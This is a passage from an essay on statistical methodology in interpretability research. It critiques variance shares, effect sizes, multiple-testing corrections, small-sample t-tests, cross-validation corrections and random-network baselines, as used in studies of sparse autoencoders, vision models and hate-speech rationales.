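so F grows with n even if σ²_condition is tiny. The three Pythia SAEs had mean simulation scores of 0.682, 0.602 and 0.756. With about 250 features each, the published standard deviations give F ≈ 13.5 and p ≈ 0.000002. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the contribution of architecture in the same data as negligible. Both statements can be true, because the ANOVA detects a difference between these three SAEs and the variance component measures how small it is compared with everything else.

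### Does the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

The paper's main claim is that pipeline choices account for more variance than architecture does, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the main text attributes 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to architecture, while the appendix gives 50% and 2%.

The claim compares the sum of four pipeline components with one component, architecture. If all five were equally large, the pipeline would still total 80% and architecture 20%. Individual pipeline components are not always larger than architecture. For detection on Apertus, the appendix reports 15% for architecture, 9% for the explainer and 13% for paraphrasing.

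The architecture component is also very uncertain because it is estimated from three SAEs per model. A variance estimated from three values has two degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval runs from about a quarter to 40 times the estimate. The published interval for the 2% share, from 1% to 5%, is far too narrow to include this uncertainty. With one SAE per architecture, the data also can't separate the effect of architecture from random variation between training runs.

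A bigger problem is that the components seem to measure different things. The pipeline shares match the variance of a single feature's scores across conditions, while the architecture share matches the variance of the three SAEs' mean scores. For simulation on Pythia, shares recomputed this way from the published means, standard deviations and ICCs are 46% for the draw, 41% for the corpus and 2% for architecture, compared with published values of 50%, 38% and 2%. Single features vary far more than averages over hundreds of features, so this comparison favours the pipeline.

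A fairer comparison uses mean scores throughout. The table shows the published shares for Pythia next to the standard deviation of the mean scores across conditions.

| What varied | Simulation: share | Simulation: SD of means | Detection: share | Detection: SD of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 0.060 | 60% | 0.014 |
| Draw | 50% | 0.239 | 20% | 0.007 |
| Explainer | 5% | 0.009 | 11% | 0.004 |
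| Paraphrase | 4% | 0.017 | 8% | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 2% | 0.077 | 1% | 0.012 |

For simulation, the draw is still by far the largest source of variance, but architecture is now second. For detection, architecture matters about as much as the corpus and more than the draw. Van der Ben and colleagues say that mean scores were stable across most conditions. This is true of detection, but mean simulation scores varied across draws.

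Their warning about comparing scores from different papers therefore holds, especially for simulation. Comparing scores within one paper is safer, because a shift that affects both SAEs equally cancels out. But even within a paper, scores for the same SAE can differ between experiments. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had a mean detection score of 0.700 in the architecture experiment, compared with 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two. In the explainer experiment, the same SAE averaged 0.617 with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. BatchTopK's apparent advantage over the other SAEs is no larger than the difference between its own scores in the two experiments, perhaps because different features qualified for each. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a reporting checklist to catch such problems.

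### Cohen's d depends on its denominator

Cohen's d expresses a gain in standard deviations:

d = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / s_pooled

where s_pooled combines the standard deviations of the two conditions. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The trouble is that explanation scores have several standard deviations to choose from. Suppose a new SAE raises the average score by 0.03:

| Standard deviation taken over | Value | d | Chance that a random new value beats a random old one |
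|---|---|---|---|
| Features, each scored in one draw | 0.15 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Features, each averaged over several draws | 0.10 | 0.3 | 58% |
| Runs, each averaged over many features | 0.01 | 3 | 98% |

The gain is the same in every row. Averaging over draws reduces measurement noise, so d rises even though the features are no more interpretable. If the ICC were about 0.3, averaging five draws would cut the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10. In the last row, d measures how consistently one training method beats the other, not how much a typical feature improves, and the conventional labels don't apply to it. A paper that reports d should therefore name the denominator and give the raw gain.

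Van der Ben and colleagues calculate d over features. Their largest value on Pythia is −0.44, for the difference between the simulation scores of Matryoshka and Standard. They describe all the differences on Apertus as small, but the published detection scores don't fit that description. BatchTopK and Matryoshka differ by 0.081, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. If both have the same number of features, d is about 0.7. Dividing by BatchTopK's standard deviation alone would give 0.5, and dividing by Matryoshka's alone would give 1.5.

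Eta squared is the corresponding measure for ANOVA, the share of the total sum of squares that lies between conditions:

η² = SS_between / SS_total

The η² in Chen's formula is the same quantity, with texts as the conditions. For the simulation scores of the three Pythia SAEs, η² is about 0.035, despite the tiny p-value. Like d, η² depends on which variance is used. With two equally large conditions, η² = d²/(d² + 4), so the gain of 0.03 explains 1% of the variance between features or 69% of the variance between runs. η² also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance differences between the means count as explained variance.

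### Do higher scores go with greater usefulness?

An effect size can't show whether a gain in score makes an SAE more useful. The 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained provide some evidence about usefulness for steering. For each SAE, they amplified 100 features while a language model followed instructions. A judge model rated whether the text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

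Their overall rank correlation of about 0.30 is Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of SAEs. It means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% interval for τ runs from 0.16 to 0.42. The sample size is 90 SAEs, not 4,005 pairs, and the SAEs come from only three language models.

Sparsity may explain part of the association. Among the SAEs with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54, but it was −0.22 with 520 active features and −0.05 with 820. Across the six sparsity levels, τ averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Researchers commonly compare architectures at the same sparsity, and these results give them little reason to expect the better-scoring SAE to steer better.

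The results for individual subgroups need caution. Wang and colleagues tested 14 subgroups, and only two associations remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, those for the sparsest SAEs and for the language model Qwen-2.5-3B. The ranges labelled as 95% intervals for the subgroups also come from permutations, so they show the values of τ expected if there were no association, rather than the uncertainty around each estimate. This is why the estimate of 0.46 for Qwen lies outside its range of −0.25 to 0.25.

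Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's certainty about the next token. This improved steering, and τ fell to −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.07). But this τ relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. An SAE that steers badly at first can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than the others. The result therefore doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs steer better after good features have been selected. Correlating interpretability with the steering scores after selection would test this directly.

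## Explanation quality in larger vision models: many tests at once

A study that crosses several models with several datasets, explanation methods and metrics can easily involve more than a hundred tests, some of which will be significant by chance. A recent comparison of small and large vision models corrects for this. But the correction assumes that each p-value is right, and even after correction, a handful of models isn't good evidence about model size in general.

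### Eleven models and 150 tests

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, asked whether larger or pretrained image classifiers have better explanations. They used 11 models with 7 to 303 million parameters: four ResNets and three DenseNets trained from scratch, pretrained versions of one ResNet and one DenseNet, and two pretrained vision transformers (ViTs).

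The models classified chest X-rays for COVID-19, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). All three datasets include masks that mark the relevant region of an image, such as infected lung tissue or the animal. Five methods (saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation) produced heat maps, and two metrics compared each heat map with the mask:

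- **Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA):** if the mask has K pixels, RRA is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside it.
- **Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP):** the average of P_pos, the share of positive relevance inside the mask, and P_neg, the share of negative relevance outside it.

If the mask covers a share m of the image, a random heat map scores about m on RRA. The masks cover 18% of the image on average for COVID-19, 30% for pets and 1.4% for pneumothorax. The near-zero RRA scores on pneumothorax (0.009 to 0.033) are therefore around chance level. On DPP, a random heat map with both signs scores (m + 1 − m)/2 = 0.5. Grad-CAM has only positive values, and a random positive heat map would score m/2, rather than the baseline of 0 that Cedro and Chlebus give. For pets, m/2 is 0.15, and Grad-CAM scored 0.16 to 0.23.

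They compared model sizes within each of the three families. In two of the families, they also compared pretrained starting weights with untrained ones. These five comparisons, repeated across three datasets, five explanation methods and two metrics, make 150 tests. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare three or four models and the Mann-Whitney test to compare two.

After correction, 42 of the 90 tests of size were significant, and the largest model came first in 11 of them. That is close to the 14 or so expected if the order within each family were random, since each family has only one largest model and up to three smaller ones. It is fairer to compare the largest model in each family with the smallest. The largest had the higher mean RRA in 17 of 45 such comparisons, or 14 of 30 without pneumothorax. This supports the paper's title, but not the idea that smaller models are better.

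Of the 60 tests of pretraining, 30 were significant, 15 of them in favour of the pretrained model. Fourteen of the 30 involve a pretrained DenseNet that failed to converge on two of the datasets. The pretrained ResNet did better than the non-pretrained one in 8 of its 12 significant comparisons, including all four on pets, so the even split overall does not hold in every case.

### Three corrections

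If m null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^m. For 20 tests this is 64%. The same effect produced apparent brain "activity" in a dead salmon in a well-known imaging demonstration. With 150 tests, at least one false positive is almost certain, and the expected number is 7.5.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, where α is the overall error rate, usually 5%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with α/(m + 1 − i), stopping at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction also sorts them, but it finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those before it. With five p-values, the thresholds are:

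| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, reject | 0.010, reject | 0.010, reject |
| 0.012 | 0.010, keep | 0.0125, reject | 0.020, reject |
| 0.020 | 0.010, keep | 0.0167, keep | 0.030, reject |
| 0.030 | 0.010, keep | 0.025, keep | 0.040, reject |
| 0.200 | 0.010, keep | 0.050, keep | 0.050, keep |

Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across the tests. Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate by hand.

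Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. This guarantee is weaker than Holm's, but it is sensible when researchers are screening many comparisons for patterns to follow up. If a paper's main claim depends on a single comparison, Holm is the better choice.

Cedro and Chlebus applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the whole set of tests. With 72 rejections out of 150, a raw p-value had to be below about 0.024 to count as significant, compared with 0.0003 under Bonferroni. If the p-values are valid, we should expect roughly three or four of the 72 findings to be false. The procedure's limit on false findings holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. But related tests tend to produce false positives together, and Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP had almost identical scores throughout this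 study.

### What belongs in the family

Any correction depends on m, the number of tests, so researchers should define the family of tests before they see the results. They can do this by writing down the claim and then listing every test that could have supported it. The list should include each metric, layer, dataset and setting, whether or not it ends up in the paper.

Suppose a team tests every combination of four layers, three metrics and two settings, and reports only the best result, with p = 0.004. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for 24 tests is 0.096, but a reader who sees only one test can't know that the adjustment is needed.

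Naming one metric and one layer as primary keeps the family of tests small. If the team has lost count of what it tried, it can settle on one analysis and run a single test on fresh data (from new training runs, if the claim is about a training method).

### When the choice of competitors changes the verdict

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, object that these corrections make the conclusion about two methods depend on which other methods are in the study. If we drop the comparison with p = 0.200 from the five above, Holm's thresholds become 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and we reject all four remaining null hypotheses instead of two, even though the data behind those four comparisons haven't changed.

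They demonstrate this with published accuracies of 23 methods for classifying time series on 108 datasets. They took four of the methods and tested them alongside every possible set of four others from the remaining 19, which gave 3,876 comparisons. Under Holm's correction, the same four methods showed four different patterns of significant differences, and the most common pattern appeared in only 48% of comparisons. A researcher who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one could therefore add competitors until the difference stops being significant.

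They also argue that a proper correction would have to count every discarded variant of a new method, which they consider infeasible, so they conclude that correcting is probably fruitless. Their alternative, the Multi-Comparison Matrix, shows three statistics for each pair of methods: the mean difference, the count of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Adding another method to the comparison doesn't change these results for existing pairs. They recommend reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two methods differ on the benchmark, not as evidence about new data.

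The matrix is a good way to present results, but it doesn't stop false positives from accumulating. By default it prints results with p < 0.05 in bold, and five methods make ten pairs. In the paper's example, one pair in bold has a mean difference in accuracy of 0.0033 and p = 0.049, which would not be significant after Holm's correction. Readers will probably treat bold results as conclusive, regardless of the instructions. The instability is also less troubling when the family of comparisons is fixed in advance, because nobody can choose the competitors to suit the result. I would publish both the full matrix and the corrected p-values for the planned comparisons.

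### Scores from the same images and the same runs

Correcting for multiple tests does not help if the individual p-values are wrong. The Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney tests assume independent groups, which would be false if all the models explained the same images. Cedro and Chlebus scored each model on 200 random test images for each of three training seeds and pooled the 600 scores. They do not state whether models with the same seed shared the same 200 images, but their description makes it likely. Even if they did not, some overlap is almost unavoidable. Two independent draws of 200 from the COVID-19 test set, which has about 437 images, would have about 92 in common.

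In an earlier study, *Beyond the Black Box*, the same researchers (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024) used unpaired tests even though they scored four ResNets on the same 437 chest X-rays. They found no significant difference in 11 of 12 tests.

Ignoring the pairing makes real differences harder to detect, because some images are easier for every model. RRA depends on mask size, which varies a lot between images but is the same for all models. In the 2024 study, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 had mean P_pos scores of 0.308 and 0.292 for saliency maps over 145 images of healthy lungs. An unpaired t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives t = 1.8 and p = 0.07. If the two models' scores correlated at 0.5 across images, a paired test would give t = 2.6 and p = 0.01. The 11 non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

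Pooling the seeds has the opposite effect. The 600 scores for each model in the 2026 study come from three training runs, so the sample size for a claim about an architecture is three. Model size had its largest effect, measured by η², for Grad-CAM on COVID-19. Mean RRA rose from 0.221 for the smallest DenseNet to 0.285 and 0.323 for the larger ones, with standard deviations between runs of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04. The published p-value is below 0.01, but an ANOVA that treats each run as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.07 (F = 4.2 with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom).

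Most of Cedro and Chlebus's scores vary little between seeds, but these vary more, even though the paper describes the variation as consistently small. The choice of 200 images alone could make a DenseNet's mean vary by at most about 0.03, so the training runs themselves probably differed.

### Power computed from the observed effect

Cedro and Chlebus also estimated the power of each test in the 2026 study. They resampled the observed scores 1,000 times, repeated the test each time and counted how often p was below 0.05. This treats the observed difference as if it were the true one, which makes the result little more than another way of writing the p-value. For a test based on a normal distribution, with an observed difference of z standard errors, this post hoc power is approximately

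power ≈ Φ(|z| − 1.96)

A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%, 0.01 to about 73%, and 0.20 to about 25%. The published results follow this pattern closely. Five tests with an adjusted p-value of 0.04 all have an estimated power between 0.68 and 0.73, despite using different datasets, metrics and types of test.

Post hoc power can't explain why a result was not significant, because every clearly non-significant test has low post hoc power, whether the study was too small or the models really were equal.

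It is more useful to calculate power for a difference that would matter. With 600 independent scores per model, a Mann-Whitney test has an 80% chance of detecting a Cliff's δ of about 0.09. (Cliff's δ is the probability that a random score from one model is higher than a random score from the other, minus the reverse probability.) By convention, a δ below about 0.15 is negligible, so the study could detect differences too small to matter, at least between these trained networks. This explains why so many of its significant effects are tiny. On COVID-19, for example, the ResNets' DPP scores for Integrated Gradients ranged only from 0.498 to 0.503, with p < 0.01. A confidence interval for each difference would have shown how small it was.

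### From these models to larger models

"These models differ on these images" and "larger models are more interpretable" are claims about different populations. In a test of the second claim, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many images or features the researchers score. Four ResNets can be ordered in 24 ways, so even if scores rose perfectly with size, an exact two-sided test would give p = 2/24 = 0.083. With three DenseNets, the lowest possible p is 0.33, and two ViTs can't provide any evidence.

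Combining the three families helps because there are 24 × 6 × 2 = 288 ways to order the models within them, so a perfect rise in all three would give p = 0.007. The models would still differ in more than size. For example, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have 21.3 and 23.5 million parameters but differ in depth.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models with 7 to 89 million parameters. The team drew about 84 features (single channels of a network) from each model. Participants saw images that activated a feature strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people judged each feature, and the team planned the sample size with a power analysis.

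With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. After a Holm correction, most differences between models were not significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, one of the oldest and smallest. This is good evidence against a large, dependable gain from size, because a small model that does as well as the large ones is a counterexample. It is weaker evidence that size has no effect. The comparison for more training data, for example, uses just two pairs of models.

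A successor study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), covers far more features but fewer models. It used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers and tested 545 to 1,305 features per model. In one task, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image. In another, they described the feature in words. The analysis includes 13,400 responses from 377 people.

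The two models trained with ordinary labels scored higher on both tasks than the four foundation models (large general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2). When features are the unit of analysis, the foundation models differed from the supervised model of the same size with p < 0.001. When models are the unit, there are only six data points, and the two supervised models ranked first and second. The probability of that ranking by chance is 1 in 15, which gives a two-sided p of 0.13. The data are convincing evidence that these six models differ, but only weak evidence that foundation models in general are harder to interpret.

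Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. The rank correlation between clicking scores and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, was −0.48 (p = 0.33). With only six models, the approximate 95% interval is −0.93 to 0.55, so a strong trade-off is still possible. The correlations with performance on segmentation (outlining objects) were also negative, ranging from −0.54 to −0.77.

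Their positive findings have the same problem. Models whose features were active in small, confined regions were easier to interpret, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. But the main analysis contains 27 correlations, and the published p-values match uncorrected ones. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/720, or about 0.003. The Bonferroni threshold for 27 tests is about 0.002, so even a perfect correlation would not have passed. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that having only six architectures limits their statistical power.

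Testing more features can't correct an error that affects a whole model either. Colin and colleagues repeated the 2023 task for two of its models, but replaced the strongly activating example images with uninformative ones. Participants should have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, 83% compared with 80%, but the ViT is further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23.

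## Hate-speech explanations: a paired t-test on about ten observations

Training a model many times takes a lot of compute, so comparisons of explanations often use about ten numbers. A paired t-test on ten differences can detect only large effects, and the effects it detects tend to look larger than they are. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in a study of models that detect hate speech. The paper does not state what the ten observations are, and readers need to know this to interpret the results.

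### What the study compared

The models classify social media posts, and the words they attend to most serve as the explanation for each decision. They learn from annotators' labels and rationales, which are the words annotators marked as reasons for a label. Annotators often disagree about both, so Muscato and colleagues compared training on the majority view ("hard" labels and rationales) with training on graded values that preserve the disagreement ("soft" labels and rationales).

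They used about 20,000 English posts and 7,000 Portuguese comments, and mainly two training methods. MRP first learns to predict hidden parts of the human rationales and then learns to classify, while SRA learns both tasks together. The explanation scores cover three properties:

- **Plausibility** is the overlap between the model's words and the human rationale. Token-F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sets. IoU-F1 counts an explanation as a match if the overlap passes a threshold, such as half of all the words in either set. AUPRC, the soft version, measures how well the model's attention ranks rationale words above other words.
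- **Faithfulness** is about whether the words really drive the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.
- **Complexity** is about how widely the attention spreads over the text.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels and rationales generally improve the scores, and that SRA's explanations are more plausible than MRP's. They base both conclusions on comparisons of single scores in a table, without a significance test. They also trained with one fixed seed, so we can't tell from the table how much the scores would vary between runs.

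### What the ten observations are

The t-tests compare two metrics for the same trained models, such as accuracy and F1 score, rather than comparing methods. The paper gives the sample size only as n ≈ 10, but the published scores show what the pairs are. The main table lists ten configurations (combinations of training method, label type and loss function) for English and nine for Portuguese. Across the ten English configurations, accuracy exceeds F1 by 0.0111 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0060. This gives d = 1.84, which matches the published value, so the observations are configurations rather than seeds or folds.

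These configurations are not an independent sample. They were all trained on the same posts, five are variants of SRA and four are variants of MRP, and Muscato and colleagues selected them because they performed best.

Most of the null hypotheses are also uninformative. There is no reason to expect Token-F1 and IoU-F1 to have the same average, since they score overlap by different rules. Finding a significant difference between them reveals nothing about the explanations. One comparison does have a useful interpretation, because the model's confidence in the full text cancels out:

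comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(prediction | marked words) − p(prediction | all other words)

A positive difference means the marked words support the prediction better than the rest of the text does. For the hard metrics in English, the average difference was about 0.33.

Muscato and colleagues also describe some metrics as significantly correlated, apparently on the basis of these tests. But a paired test can't establish a correlation, because adding 0.1 to every value of one metric would change t without changing the correlation. They call comprehensiveness and sufficiency strongly negatively correlated, but the correlation for the hard metrics in English is −0.52. Even if the ten configurations were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.87 to 0.16.

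### Only large effects can be significant

Muscato and colleagues remark that all their significant differences came with large effect sizes. This sounds reassuring, but with ten pairs it could hardly have been otherwise. In a paired design, they calculate Cohen's d by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences, so

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n) = d√n

With nine degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. The observed d must therefore exceed 2.26/√10, or about 0.72, which is close to the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. They acknowledge that only relatively large effects are likely to be significant in such a small sample.

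Their correction for false discoveries makes significance even harder to reach. In English, the hard and soft versions of sufficiency differed with d = 1.06. The uncorrected p-value is about 0.008, but it rose to 0.051 after correction for six tests.

A small difference can produce a large d. The d of 1.84 for accuracy and F1 comes from a gap of about one percentage point, and it is large because the gap varied little between configurations. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores instead would give a d of about 0.8.

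### How small samples exaggerate gains

The same threshold distorts published gains. Suppose a method truly raises an explanation score by 0.02, and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 0.04 (a true d of 0.5). With ten runs and that standard deviation, the observed gain must be at least 0.029 to be significant, so a sample that estimated both numbers perfectly would not reach significance. Significant results therefore come mostly from samples that overestimate the gain or underestimate the variation.

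The table shows how much this matters for ten independent, normally distributed differences. The last column is the average size of a significant gain divided by the true gain.

| True d | Power | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 times |
| 1.0 | 80% | 1.1 times |

A study with ten pairs needs a true d of about 1 for 80% power. Detecting a true d of 0.5 with the same power takes about 34 pairs. Dhar and colleagues list exaggerated effect sizes among the recurring concerns about significance tests in language technology. Reporting every planned comparison with its confidence interval, whether or not it is significant, removes the selection that causes this exaggeration.

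Exaggeration also makes significant results less likely to replicate. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, estimated the chance that an exact repetition on new data would be significant in the same direction. The estimate is slightly above 50% when the original p-value is just below 0.05, and about 75% when it is 0.01. A 95% chance requires a p-value of about 0.003 or lower. Like post hoc power, these figures have the weakness of assuming that the observed effect is the true one. Since significant effects from small samples tend to be too large, the real chances are probably lower.

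### Choosing a test by checking for normality

Muscato and colleagues first ran a Shapiro-Wilk test of normality on each set of differences. They used a paired t-test if the differences passed and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test otherwise. This procedure is common, but ten values are too few for the normality test to be of much use.

For example, suppose one training run in 20 fails and produces a wildly different score. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs include no failure, and then no check can detect the problem. The Shapiro-Wilk test is also least sensitive in small samples, where a t-test depends most on normality. It rejects normality in fewer than half of samples of ten, even when they come from a strongly skewed exponential distribution. In samples of thousands, it detects departures too small to harm a t-test.

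The final p-value also does not account for the first step, which uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose between a t-test and a Wilcoxon test. A t-test has a 5% false positive rate over all samples from a normal distribution, but here it is applied only to samples that look normal. The rate may differ for those samples, and for the Wilcoxon test on the remaining ones. This distortion is probably small compared with the effect of dependence, which the Shapiro-Wilk test does not check.

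Switching between tests also makes the results harder to compare. The published effect sizes for the Wilcoxon tests appear to be Z/√n, where Z is the standardised test statistic, although the paper calls its effect sizes Cohen's d. With ten pairs, Z/√n can't exceed 0.89, and it reaches that value whenever all ten differences have the same sign. IoU-F1 and Token-F1 in English have an effect size of 0.89, but Cohen's d for the same scores is about 1.3. Another comparison has an effect size of 0.93 and p = 0.25. That effect size is impossible with ten pairs, but both values match a test on three differences with the same sign, so some of the ten scores may have been missing.

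It is better to choose the test before seeing the data. One good option for ten pairs is a sign-flip permutation test. If the two conditions are interchangeable, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the researcher can compute the mean difference for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This test does not assume normality, but it still needs the ten differences to be independent. Its smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

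### What a new run replicates

For a claim about a training method, ten seeds or ten folds would have been better than ten configurations, but seeds and folds replicate different parts of an experiment. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts (folds) and tests on each fold once, after training on the others.

| What the researcher repeats | New training run | New training data | New test data |
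|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of one trained model | No | No | No |
| Training with a new seed on the same split | Yes | No | No |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Random splits of one dataset | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The whole experiment on a new dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Scoring the same model ten times measures only the noise in the scoring procedure, such as the randomness of a language-model judge. Ten seeds on a fixed split can support the claim that one method beats another when trained and tested on these particular posts, but not that the advantage would hold on a different sample of posts.

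How much a new seed adds depends on the algorithm. In a simulation, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured what 20 training runs on one fixed split contribute to an estimate of a model's error. The theoretical gain is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where K is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between them. This is the number of runs divided by the design effect, so 20 independent runs would give a gain of 20. The measured gain was only 2.1 for a small neural network. For extremely randomised trees it was 1.0, which means that the 19 extra runs added essentially nothing, even though the algorithm makes random choices.

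Combining seeds with folds does not multiply the sample size either. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) compares two representations of smell mixtures, using five seeds on each of five fixed folds. Their ranking changed from seed to seed, and their average correlations with the true values were almost identical (0.78769 and 0.78787). The paper warns against treating the 25 results as independent datasets.

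Language models are often trained in two stages, each with its own seed. One public collection has 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained independently and then fine-tuned with five seeds, which makes 125 models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses only one fine-tuned model from each pretraining run, for a sample size of 25, because the five that share a pretrained model are related.

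The word "seed" can also be misleading, because in some experiments a new seed changes the data split as well. It does so in *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects. On real datasets, the choice of test data accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in the difference between two methods on one metric, and 70% on another. Adding test data would reduce this uncertainty, while adding seeds would do little.

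### False positives in cross-validation

Overlapping data is a known problem for t-tests in machine learning. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, measured how often five tests find a difference between two equally accurate algorithms. A paired t-test on repeated random splits produced so many false positives that he advised against ever using it. The version based on ten-fold cross-validation was the most powerful of the five tests, but its false positive rate was also somewhat too high.

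In ten-fold cross-validation, the test sets do not overlap, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. Dietterich found that the differences between algorithms were correlated across folds of one dataset, but not across folds from independent datasets.

He recommended a different test for algorithms that are cheap enough to train ten times. It repeats two-fold cross-validation five times, so that the two training sets in each repetition have no examples in common. The test statistic is

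t = p₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5), with 5 degrees of freedom

where p₁ is the difference between the algorithms in the very first fold and sᵢ² is the variance of the two differences in repetition i. The false positive rate was acceptable in his experiments. The drawbacks are that each model learns from only half the data and that the numerator uses just one of the ten differences, which costs power. For algorithms that can be trained only once, he recommended McNemar's test, which ignores variation between training runs.

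### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, keep all the differences and widen the standard error instead. For k differences with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the formula behind the design effect can be written as

Var(d̄) = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The sample variance s_d² has an expected value of only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the differences share does not show up in their spread. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which to multiply s_d²:

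1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The ordinary t-test uses only 1/k. The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_train + n_test). The factor then becomes

1/k + n_test/n_train

For ten folds this is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.11, or about 1.45. An ordinary t of 3.0 (p = 0.015) falls to 2.06 (p of about 0.07). The smallest observed d that can be significant rises from 0.72 to about 1.04.

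Adding more random splits can't get around this, because the corrected factor never falls below 1/9 when each split uses 10% of the data for testing. With 100 such splits, the corrected factor is 0.121 and the ordinary one is 0.01, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.5.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset. The ordinary t-test on random splits produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false-positive rate was usually close to the intended rate or slightly below it. The corrected test was also more powerful than the test Dietterich recommended.

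The correction is approximate for ten-fold cross-validation. The substitute for ρ assumes that an algorithm's error on an example does not depend on which training set it learned from, so all the correlation comes from overlapping test sets. In cross-validation, the test sets do not overlap, and the correlation comes from the shared training data. Berrar nevertheless considers the corrected test suitable for cross-validation and the ordinary t-test unsuitable. The corrected test is a sensible default, but a corrected p-value of 0.04 is still borderline evidence.

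The formula does not fit new seeds on a fixed split, because those runs share their entire training and test sets. *Beyond Differences* could estimate ρ separately for each dataset, pair of methods and metric because each of its seeds also drew new test data. With a fixed split, the variation between runs contains no information about how the result would change with other data.

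## Randomly initialised networks: testing against the wrong baseline

A test with the right unit of analysis and the right correction can still use the wrong baseline. Suppose the descriptions of 100 features from a trained network score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, where guessing gives 0.50. A t-test against 0.50 gives t = 0.30/(0.15/√100) = 20, so the scorer is clearly not guessing. But if the same procedure gives 0.78 for a network with random weights, training adds only 0.02 to the score. The other 0.28 of the margin over guessing comes from the text, the architecture or the scoring procedure.

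The random network in this example is a null model, a system known to lack the learned structure in question. Researchers analyse it exactly as they analyse the trained network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of these models:

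- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
- new random weights, drawn from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
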